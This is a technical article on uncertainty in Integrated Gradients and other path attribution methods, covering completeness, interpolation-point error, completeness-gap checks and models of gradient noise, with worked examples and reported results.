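# Uncertainty in feature attributions computed along interpolation paths

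## How path attributions work and where uncertainty enters

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. If a classifier gives a photograph a 90 percent probability of showing a fireboat, a feature attribution method gives each pixel a number, its attribution, that represents the pixel's contribution to the 90 percent. Features can also be words in a sentence or columns in a medical record. Path attribution methods compute these numbers by moving gradually from a reference input to the actual input and adding up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. The best known is Integrated Gradients (IG), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced and tried on networks for image recognition, diabetic eye disease, translation and chemistry, among others.

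The attributions come without error bars, though they may need them for several separate reasons. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix the others.

### From a gradient to a path

The gradient of an output F with respect to a feature is the rate at which F changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Standard software computes the gradients for all features in one pass, so the obvious attribution is each feature's gradient times its value. This works for a linear model but can fail completely for a neural network. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-feature network whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1 and x is the only feature.

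The remedy starts with a baseline, a reference input x′ that represents the absence of the information the features might convey. For images this is usually a black picture. For text it is a row of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, but they add that this is not enough. A picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can also score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from it would include artefacts of the perturbation.

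Next comes the interpolation path, a curve γ(α) of inputs that starts at the baseline when α = 0 and ends at the input x when α = 1. At each interpolation point on the curve one takes the gradient for feature i, multiplies it by the speed at which that feature is moving, and adds up the products:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

IG is the case in which the path is a straight line, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). Each feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out in front of the integral:

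IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

IG multiplies the distance a feature moves by its average gradient along the line. In the example with the flat stretch, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the correct value.

For example, let F = x₁² + 3x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line between them is (α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is 2x₁, which rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input and averages 1. The gradient for x₂ is 3 everywhere. Both features change by 1, so their attributions equal their average gradients, 1 and 3. These sum to 4, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0).

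### Completeness, and what else the integral guarantees

That the attributions sum to the difference in output is no accident of the example. The property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. Write g(α) = F(γ(α)) for the output as a function of progress along the path. Its rate of change is the sum, over all features, of gradient times speed:

g′(α) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α)

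Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The argument does not depend on the line being straight, so completeness holds for any path with the same endpoints.

For path attributions to add up to the change in a model's output F, F must change without jumps along the path. Corners in an ordinary network's output are normally harmless because the gradient is undefined only at isolated points. But if F jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere on the path and is flat everywhere else, the gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so every attribution is zero even though the output has changed by 1.

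Some current language models have jumps of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many interchangeable blocks, and the selection can switch abruptly as the input moves along the path. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured the completeness gap of IG on one such model. This gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output it should equal, as a share of that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56 percent with 20 interpolation points, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen froze the router's selection at the one made for the real input, the gap shrank steadily, from 37 percent at 50 points to 17 percent at 200. This suggests that the switching is the main cause of the gap, though evidently not the only one.

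The speed at which one traverses the path makes no difference to the exact integral. Suppose progress along the path is s(t) in place of t, where s rises from 0 to 1. Each feature's speed picks up a factor s′(t), and the ordinary rule for substitution in an integral absorbs it. In the worked example with s = t², the gradient for x₁ at time t is 2t² and the speed is 2t. The integral of 4t³ from 0 to 1 is again 1. (This is a fact about the integral. A computer that evaluates the gradient at equal intervals of t will place its points differently under a different s, and its answer will shift a little.)

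Three more properties hold for any path fixed in advance:

- Dummy: a feature on which the output does not depend gets an attribution of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their insides are built.

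Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that path methods are the only ones with all these properties plus completeness, and that IG is the only path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and they offer four corrected versions, each of which singles out IG within a stated class of methods. Many paths remain possible if interchangeable features don't have to be treated alike.

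### Deletion and insertion scores

Nobody knows the true attributions for a real network, so researchers judge attributions indirectly. The most common tests come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), and *Learn to Rank* (2026) still describes them as widely used. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under the curve. If the pixels with the highest attributions are the ones that matter most to the prediction, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small, so lower is better. For the insertion score, one adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and higher is better.

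In the worked example, x₂ has the larger attribution. Setting x₂ back to 0 first takes the output from 4 to 1, and then removing x₁ takes it to 0. With straight lines between these values, the area under the curve is 1.5. Removing x₁ first gives outputs of 4, 3 and 0, for an area of 2.5. Both scores depend only on the order of the features. Attributions of 1 and 3 score the same as attributions of 2.9 and 3, so a good score is weak evidence that the attribution values are right.

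The scores also depend on what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image instead, because the classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to tests that alter pixels, which is that the output may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

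Completeness and these scores measure different things. Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model had very large completeness gaps, yet its IG ranking still beat random orderings on 91 percent of the outputs tested under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the advantage over random was weak, at −0.26 and −0.22. The ranking therefore appears worth keeping even when a large gap gives good reason to distrust the attributions as amounts.

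### Why running IG again reveals nothing

Once the model, the baseline, the path and the interpolation points are fixed, IG is a sum of fixed terms and gives the same result every time, apart from hardware rounding. Repeating the calculation and measuring the spread, a natural way to put an error bar on a number, therefore doesn't show how accurate the result is. In the worked example with ten equally spaced points, the last of them at the input itself, every run gives x₁ an attribution of 1.1, while the exact value is 1.

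LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, two popular alternatives to IG, vary from run to run because they randomly alter the input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with IG, which it describes as deterministic. In their reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask for random seeds and variance estimates from methods that sample, but a seed has no effect on plain IG.

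The variance of an IG attribution is defined only once we specify what varies. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) model the gradient at each point as a smooth signal plus random noise, uncorrelated from point to point, and define attribution variance as the variance that this noise causes in the final attribution. A trained network's gradient at a given point is fixed, so for their experiment they added Gaussian noise to the gradients of three simple functions and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. One of the functions, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, has a constant gradient, so the variance of 0.00992 in its IG attributions came entirely from the added noise. This figure is informative about a real network only to the extent that the network's gradients behave like the assumed noise.

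### Four sources of uncertainty

There are at least four things that can make a path attribution unreliable, and they differ in what would count as a remedy.

1. Finite sampling. A program replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of interpolation points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, although their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the completeness gap and adding points if it is too large.

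2. Gradient fluctuation. In deep networks the gradient can change erratically between neighbouring points, and Sarpong and Commey liken its behaviour to white noise that worsens with depth. Gradient variation is not an error in itself: in the worked example the gradient for x₁ goes all the way from 0 to 2, and the attribution is exactly 1. The trouble starts when the changes are so rapid that a slightly different input or set of points would give a noticeably different total.

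3. Off-data points. Halfway between a black image and a photograph lies a dim photograph, and halfway between zero and a word's embedding lies something that is no word at all. The model's training put little constraint on its gradients at such points, but IG counts them in full. One common warning sign is a high reconstruction loss, which measures how badly an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild the data) reproduces the point. QUCE is a method that trains the path itself to keep this loss low.

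4. Choice of path or baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of F = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1. Both results are exact. With both endpoints fixed, the choice of path can likewise change how the total divides among the features, though not the total.

With finite sampling, the right answer is the exact integral, and for a reasonably smooth model the computed value will approach it as more points are used. More points can also reduce the effect of gradient fluctuation to a degree, since the integral exists however rough the gradient is, but they cannot make the result stable when the input changes slightly. They do not help with off-data points, because even an exact integral with a completeness gap of zero can include gradients at inputs that never occur. The choice of path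 and baseline probably has no single right answer. Sarpong and Commey regard different baselines as different questions, and on that view the fault lies with a researcher who does not state which baseline was used.

### Attributing a model's uncertainty is another task

Uncertainty attribution is a separate line of research, easily confused with the study of uncertainty in attributions. It looks for the features that make a model uncertain about a prediction. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) uses the same path integral but replaces F, normally the probability of a class, with the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability out. In a photograph from a dogs-versus-cats dataset, IG identified a leash and a human hand as the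 regions that raised the entropy. By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference in entropy between the image and the baseline. They are still single numbers without error bars, and all four sources of uncertainty apply to them.

The two tasks overlap in one method. Using a framework by Bley and colleagues, Schiller and colleagues compute attributions for each prediction in an ensemble for the same input, then use the variance of each feature's attribution as its uncertainty attribution. Most people would call that variance uncertainty in the explanation, but it can also explain the prediction's uncertainty if the attribution method is linear in the prediction and conserves its total. Schiller and colleagues take IG to meet both conditions. They obtained their ensembles by randomly switching off parts of the network. When they repeated the procedure with new random seeds on a wine-quality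 dataset, the feature rankings based on IG correlated at 0.967 on average, against 0.128 for LIME and 0.005 for SHAP. The small remaining variation under IG comes from the random changes to the network, whereas the four sources above are all present even with a single, fixed model.

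## Error from using a finite number of interpolation points

A program cannot evaluate the gradient at infinitely many points, so it replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues cut the line from baseline to input into m equal intervals and average the gradients at the right-hand ends:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

This is a Riemann sum, which treats the gradient as constant within each interval. In the earlier example with x₁², the gradients at the ten right-hand ends are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2, which is why the attribution came out at 1.1 instead of 1. Every interval contributes too much, because the gradient is highest at its right-hand end. The left-hand ends, where the gradient is lowest, give 0.9. The midpoints, with gradients 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9, give exactly 1.

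### How large the error can be

Suppose the gradient for feature i changes at a rate of at most C as α goes from 0 to 1. Within an interval of width 1/m, the true gradient differs from its right-hand value by at most C times the distance still to go. The difference is therefore zero at the right-hand end and at most C/m at the left-hand end, and the area between the two values is at most that of a triangle, C/(2m²). With m intervals and the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ in front, the bound is:

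error ≤ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · C/(2m)

For x₁² with ten points, C = 2 and the bound is 0.1. The actual error equals this bound because the gradient rises at a constant rate. Doubling the number of points halves the bound.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) gives the corresponding bound for the total error over all features, L‖Δ‖²/(2m), where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the line and L is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes per unit of length. Doubling the distance to the baseline therefore quadruples the bound if L stays the same. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) shows that squared step lengths also control the total error on curved paths, for models with a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

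Midpoints usually give a smaller error. Their error is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · M/(24m²), where M is the largest second derivative of the gradient along the path. For F = x₁³, ten right-hand points give 1.155 and ten midpoints give 0.9975, against an exact value of 1. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a larger test on a simulation whose exact attributions can be calculated from a formula. The midpoint rule's relative error fell from 0.004 with 5 points to about 0.000001 with 300, roughly the 3,600-fold drop expected from 1/m² scaling.

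Gauss–Legendre quadrature spaces and weights m points so that the sum is exact for every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. Captum, a popular software library, uses this rule with 50 points by default, according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a network to suit the rule. It takes graphs, such as molecules, and its output is a polynomial of degree at most 16 in the input features. The gradient then has degree at most 15, so eight points suffice, and the remaining error came from rounding. The restriction lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of five datasets. However, ordinary IG with 50 points on the same network did almost as well in tests that remove or keep the top-ranked parts of a graph, so its integration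 error was apparently too small to affect those scores.

Many image networks are much less smooth because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Along a straight line, the gradient of such a network is constant over short stretches and jumps between them. A jump of size J inside an interval can cause an error of up to J/m with right-hand points or J/(2m) with midpoints, multiplied by the distance the feature moves. Adding points still reduces this bound, but with midpoints it shrinks as 1/m rather than 1/m².

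Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that computes the integral exactly. It locates every jump in the gradient along the line, takes one gradient per stretch between jumps and multiplies it by the length of the stretch. On three networks for CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, this took about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients per image on average. They also counted how many evenly spaced points an approximation needs to come within 5 percent of the exact attributions and stay there. Left-hand sums needed 137, 150 and 269 points on average, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left-hand and right-hand sums, needed 92, 92 and 223. It was less accurate than either sum for some images, but it takes almost no extra computation, and they recommend it.

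### Random points instead of a regular grid

Some methods draw the interpolation points at random. The average of m random gradients is correct in expectation, and its standard error is:

SEᵢ = |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · sᵢ/√m

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's gradient over the points drawn. For x₁² the gradient is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.577. With 100 random points the standard error is about 0.058. A right-hand grid of 100 points has an error of 0.01, and random sampling would need some 3,300 points to bring its standard error down to that.

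The difference widens as m grows, because the grid's error falls as 1/m for a smooth model and the random error only as 1/√m. Kamalov and colleagues derive these rates for a weighted variant of IG. In their test on an S-shaped function of three variables, the grid's error was orders of magnitude smaller than the random error for the same number of gradient evaluations.

Random points offer a standard error in return, but it measures only sampling error, meaning how much the average would change if one drew new points. It approaches zero as the number of points grows, even if the training data contained nothing like those points or the baseline was a poor choice. The formula also doesn't work for a grid. Applied to the ten midpoints for x₁², it gives 0.19, although the attribution is exact.

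Some methods have error from random sampling as well as from using a finite number of interpolation points. *GRALIS* (2026) combines randomly sampled groups of features with a midpoint sum along each path. Its error bound has one term for the sampling, which holds only with a stated probability, and another for the midpoint sum, which always holds.

Attributions computed by random sampling can rank tokens consistently even when their values are inaccurate. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses Expected Gradients, a relative of IG that draws both the baseline and the interpolation point at random. It applies the method to the credal width of a language model's answer, which is the distance between the lower and upper probabilities that the model assigns to it. On four synthetic questions, changing the number of samples barely altered the order of the tokens, with a median rank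 correlation of 0.995. But the attributions differed by 16 percent, and the median completeness gap was 0.065 on a quantity that runs from 0 to 1.

### What the completeness gap can and cannot detect

The exact attributions are usually unknown, but by completeness they sum to F(x) − F(x′), which can be computed by running the model twice. Checking the completeness gap, the difference between this total and the sum of the estimated attributions, therefore takes little compute. Captum can return the gap along with the attributions, under the name "convergence delta".

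Feng and colleagues prove exactly what this check measures. As in the derivation of completeness, let g(α) be the output at progress α along the line. The approximate attributions of all features add up to the average of its rate of change g′ at the m points, while the exact integral of g′ is F(x) − F(x′). Subtracting one from the other gives:

Σᵢ (approximate IGᵢ) − [F(x) − F(x′)] = (1/m) Σₖ g′(k/m) − ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

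The left side is the signed completeness gap, and the right side is the quadrature error of a Riemann sum for g′. The proof assumes that F is smooth, so it does not cover outputs that jump, as in Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model.

The equality tests only the sum of the attributions, but a user wants an accurate attribution for each feature. Consider F = x₁² − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. A right-hand Riemann sum with ten points gives 1.1 and −1.1, so both attributions are 10 percent too large in magnitude. The gap is still zero, because the attributions sum to zero and the output does not change between the baseline and the input. The gap is also zero with a single point, which gives attributions of 2 and −2.

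Swain and Singhi (2024) note in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error. If the gap is 0.3, the absolute errors of the individual features add up to at least 0.3. That total could still be large when the gap is only 0.001.

Cancellation on this scale also happens in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the standard advice to use enough points for the attributions to add up to approximately the right total, then compared the attributions with the exact ones. The mean relative errors on their three networks were 25, 24 and 45 percent. They also found cases where 5 points happened to give a very accurate result but 4 or 6 gave a very poor one. They therefore counted an approximation as accurate only if it stayed accurate with up to five more points.

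A better check is to repeat the calculation with more points and compare the results feature by feature. In the example with x₁² − x₂², going from 10 to 20 right-hand points changes the attributions from ±1.1 to ±1.05, an error that can't be seen in the gap. Achara and colleagues made both comparisons when they replaced random sampling with dense grids. They also checked the gap for each baseline before averaging, since errors from different baselines can cancel too. The largest gap on the four questions was about 0.00001 when the baseline was another prompt, aligned token by token. For one question they averaged over 128 baselines, using 2,048 points for five difficult ones and 512 for the rest, which required 73,216 gradients in all.

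The number of interpolation points used for language models varies widely between papers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings from 100 to 1,500 points and, based only on the completeness gap, chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used 7. Its appendix repeats the analysis with fewer points. The main result, a difference in similarity between attributions, is 0.06 with one point, 0.10 with two or three, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. The conclusion probably doesn't depend on using exactly 7 points, though a run with 50 would test this better than runs with fewer than 7.

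### Placing the points where they matter

Evenly spaced interpolation points are denser than necessary where the gradient hardly changes. Moving them is equivalent to traversing the same path at a different speed, which does not change the exact integral. Any benefit must therefore come from a smaller numerical error.

RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, minimises the error bound directly. For a left-hand sum with points α₀, α₁ and so on, and a gradient h(α) for a given feature, the bound is approximately

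½ Σₖ |h′(αₖ)| · (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²

Each interval adds to the error bound the gradient's rate of change times the square of the interval's width. If the gradient changes four times as fast in one half of the path as in the other, the bound is smallest when that half has twice as many points as the other.

The procedure runs once per model. Swain and Singhi took 200 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, and computed gradients at 128 evenly spaced points for each. They averaged the absolute differences between neighbouring gradients over all pixels and photographs to estimate |h′| along the path. They then used a standard optimiser to search for the set of points with the lowest bound, and used that set for every other image. For IG, the gradient changed fastest about a tenth of the way from black to the photograph, where the image becomes bright enough for the model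 to recognise.

They tested the result on about 40,000 images with the image classifier InceptionV3. The tests also covered two methods related to IG: BlurIG, whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one, and Guided IG, whose path is chosen during the computation. The figures are completeness gaps relative to the change in output.

| Points | IG | IG with RiemannOpt | BlurIG | BlurIG with RiemannOpt | Guided IG | Guided IG with RiemannOpt |
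|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 | 0.786 | 0.666 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 | 0.788 | 0.731 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 | 0.725 | 0.711 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

The claimed fourfold reduction in interpolation points holds for BlurIG, which does as well with 16 optimised points as with 64 ordinary ones. For plain IG, 16 optimised points do slightly worse than 32 ordinary ones, and at 128 points optimising no longer helps. Guided IG gains little, possibly because its path changes when the points change. Swain and Singhi also report insertion scores up to 20 percent higher, but they acknowledge that this score does not measure closeness to the integral.

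A year earlier, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, had tried a simpler rule based on the model's output. In their example, the probability for the correct class reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path, compared with 0.89 at the end. Their method divides the path into a few equal intervals, runs the model at the boundaries, and allots points to each interval in proportion to the square root of the change in output. Allotting points in proportion to the change itself left almost none for intervals where the output changed little. Within each interval, the points are evenly spaced.

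On InceptionV3 and ImageNet, this reached a completeness gap of 0.02 with 2.7 times fewer points than a uniform grid, and a gap of 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. The extra model runs took at most 3.2 percent of the total time. Using more than eight intervals worsened the results because some intervals then received too few points.

These reductions are for an equal completeness gap, and attributions with equal gaps may not be equally accurate. Like the gap, the rule can miss gradient changes that cancel in the output. For x₁² − x₂², the output is zero all along the line, so the rule can't determine where to place points, although both gradients change throughout. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates points where the output changes, but reports that this has only a minor effect on ordinary IG. Neither Bhat and Raychowdhury nor Swain and Singhi compared their schemes with Gauss–Legendre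 points, Captum's default, so it is unclear how much either scheme would improve on them.

### What more points leave unchanged

Adding interpolation points removes the error of the sum but none of the other three sources of uncertainty. Where the gradient fluctuates, a finer grid captures the fluctuations along one path more accurately, but a slightly different input has a different path with its own fluctuations. Niwarthana and colleagues point out that their bound depends on how smoothly the gradient changes, not on whether the path stays near real data, so the integration can be accurate even when the points are far from the data.

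Attributions can have a small numerical error and still account for the wrong change if the baseline is altered. In one of the synthetic questions from Achara and colleagues, adding a decisive test result to the prompt lowered the credal width by 0.479. To use the prompt without the test result as a baseline, they had to align the two prompts token by token, which altered the baseline and turned the drop into a rise of 0.003. The IG attributions added up to that rise with an error of about 0.00001, but the rise had little to do with the original change.

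## How gradient variation along a path affects the attributions

Gradient fluctuation remains a problem even when the sum matches the integral. There are several ways to measure it, and they can disagree.

### Measures of gradient variation

The gradient for feature i at progress α along a straight line is hᵢ(α), and the distance the feature moves is Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

- Gradient norm: √(Σᵢ hᵢ(α)²), which is how steep the output is at that point in its steepest direction.
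- Gradient variance: ∫hᵢ² dα − (∫hᵢ dα)², which is how far one feature's gradient strays from its average over the path.
- Step-to-step change: hᵢ(αₖ₊₁) − hᵢ(αₖ) between neighbouring interpolation points, usually squared and averaged.
- Curvature: how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of F, contains this for every direction.
- Directional derivative: g′(α) = Σᵢ hᵢ(α)Δᵢ, which is how fast the output changes along the path itself.

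A large gradient variance does not mean the attribution is wrong. In the earlier example with x₁², the gradient 2α has a variance of ∫4α² dα − 1 = 1/3, although the exact attribution is 1. The gradient varies because the output is more sensitive to x₁ when x₁ is larger, and IG is designed to average over such changes.

The variance also ignores the order of the gradients. At the ten midpoints used earlier for x₁², the mean squared step between neighbouring gradients is 0.04. If another function had the same ten gradients in random order, it would have the same variance and attribution, but a mean squared step of about 0.73. Rapid jumps are more worrying than a slow drift, because a slightly different input could easily produce different jumps. Mean squared steps are only comparable at equal spacing, as when Niwarthana and colleagues compare two kinds of path through genotype data.

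### Flat along the path, steep across it

Suppose two pixels both increase by 1 along the path, and their gradients are +5 and −5 for 70 percent of it. The directional derivative there is 5 − 5 = 0, so the output does not change. Yet that part of the path adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the first pixel's attribution and −3.5 to the second's. These amounts cancel in the sum, so the completeness gap cannot be used to detect them.

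Whether this credit is spurious depends on how the model behaves away from the path. If F is 5(x₁ − x₂) everywhere, the output is proportional to the difference between the two pixels, and large opposite attributions are correct. Suppose instead that F varies as 0.05·sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) on this stretch. Where x₁ = x₂, the gradients are still +5 and −5, but this term never moves the output by more than 0.05 in either direction. Making the first pixel brighter by 0.0314 throughout the stretch would swap the signs of the two attributions.

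The gradient in this example is constant over the whole stretch, so its variance, its step-to-step change and the curvature on the path are all zero. The only clue is that the gradient norm is large while the directional derivative is zero.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found the same contrast in an image classifier. On the line from black to one photograph, the directional derivative was close to zero from α = 0.3 onwards, while the gradient norm stayed high. They report that the gradient norm exceeds the size of the directional derivative by an order of magnitude. Their explanation is that images with very high and very low scores lie very close to any point on the line, so the output has to be steep between them.

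An order of magnitude is unsurprising, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with the gradient. If the path ran in a random direction, nearly all of the gradient would point across it, even in a well-behaved model. The effect on the attributions depends on whether these sideways parts cancel over the whole path. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at all other steps and found that they tend to correlate, so the cancellation is incomplete. They therefore developed Guided IG, which chooses a path that avoids large gradients.

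Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) made a larger measurement, on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the output had completed 90 percent of its rise and computed attributions for the two parts separately. By completeness, the attributions from the later part sum to only a tenth of the change in output. The table gives averages, using the norm as the size of a set of attributions.

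| Model | Share of the path before the cut | Size of later attributions relative to earlier ones | Cosine similarity of earlier and later attributions | Cosine similarity of later attributions and full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The full IG result therefore mostly reflects the part of the path where the output hardly changes. For Inception-v3, the ratio of 2.48 is close to the ratio of the two parts' lengths (0.72/0.28 ≈ 2.6), so the flat part appears to contribute roughly in proportion to its length.

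A removal test suggests that much of the attribution from the flat part of the path is noise. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, attributions from the earlier part of the path scored 0.284, full IG scored 0.249, and attributions from the later, flat part scored 0.157. The flat part's ranking still had some value, so its attributions aren't pure noise.

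These results are for logits, the scores that a final softmax step turns into probabilities. The gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99. IG for a probability can therefore give much less weight to a flat stretch where the model is already confident.

*IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a transformer's output to its layers, calls the problem "sensitivity without response". *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) places its origin near the start of the path. A straight line introduces fine detail at the same rate as coarse shapes, and the paper argues that this detail can cause erratic gradients early on. The measurements by Miglani and colleagues point to the later part of the path instead, at least for their three models.

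### The gradient as signal plus noise

If the fluctuation behaves like random noise, one can calculate how much of it survives in the attribution. Following Kamalov and colleagues, write the gradient as hᵢ(α) = μᵢ(α) + ξᵢ(α), a fixed signal plus noise with mean zero. Let K(α, β) be the covariance of the noise at two points α and β on the path. The noise changes the attribution by Δᵢ∫ξᵢ dα, and the expected square of this is the attribution variance:

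Var(Aᵢ) = Δᵢ² · E[∫ξᵢ(α) dα · ∫ξᵢ(β) dβ] = Δᵢ² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ K(α, β) dα dβ

The double integral is the average covariance over all pairs of points on the path, so noise tends to average out if it changes sign frequently along the path, but not if it keeps the same sign throughout.

When a feature moves by 1 and the gradient noise has variance 1 at every interpolation point, the variance of the attribution depends on how the noise is correlated along the path. If the noise is independent from point to point, m points give a variance of 1/m. If the covariance between the noise at positions α and β is exp(−|α − β|/ℓ), with a correlation length ℓ of 0.05, integrating over both positions gives a variance of 2ℓ − 2ℓ²(1 − e^(−1/ℓ)), or about 0.095. If the noise is the same at every point, the variance is 1.

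| Interpolation points | Independent noise | Correlation length 0.05 | Fully correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.128 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 1 |

With a correlation length of 0.05, the noise along the whole path averages out as if there were only ten or eleven independent draws, so going from 100 points to 1,000 does not reduce it further. If the noise is fully correlated, averaging along the path does not reduce it at all. The correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues observed suggest that the independent case does not describe real image networks well.

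Kamalov and colleagues assume white noise, which has no correlation between any two distinct points. In their formula, K is a spike, σ²δ(α − β), and the attribution variance is σ²Δᵢ² no matter how fine the grid is. Here σ² is the strength of the noise, whose variance at any single point would be infinite. Their simulation is closer to the independent column above. Its variance of 0.00992 is what independent noise at 100 points would give, and using ten times as many points would have cut it to about 0.001.

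Independent noise also conflicts with completeness. In a real network the attributions must sum to F(x) − F(x′), so if the outputs at the endpoints are fixed, a higher value for one attribution requires lower values for others. Noise added separately to three gradients doesn't satisfy this constraint. In the simulation the sum would have a variance of about 0.03 (a standard deviation of about 0.17), even though the outputs at both ends are fixed. The covariance formula remains valid for each feature on its own, but one shouldn't treat the errors of different features as unrelated.

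### What the noise could represent

Since a trained network's gradient at a given input is fixed, K describes something real only if something else varies.

The input is one possible source of variation, because a slightly different photograph has a different path. Miglani and colleagues tested this with ten random perturbations per image, each changing the normalised pixel values by up to 0.05. The largest resulting change in the IG attributions, relative to their size, averaged 57 percent for Inception-v3, 81 percent for ResNet-50 and 71 percent for VGG-19. When the input varies, it is quite possible for the gradient changes to be fully correlated along the path, because a perturbation can change the gradient in the same direction at many points.

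The network itself can also be varied. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) notes that SmoothGrad averages over altered inputs, while FusionGrad can also average over altered network parameters. Retraining varies the parameters more thoroughly. In the genotype study by Niwarthana and colleagues, IG attributions from five training seeds had an average rank correlation of only 0.52. This disagreement is hard to interpret as noise, because networks trained from different seeds may rely on different genetic variants, in which case correct attributions should differ.

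The noise may also be only a modelling device. The gradients along a single path are not enough to separate μ from ξ. For x₁², one could call 2α the signal, or call 1 the signal and 2α − 1 noise with a variance of 1/3.

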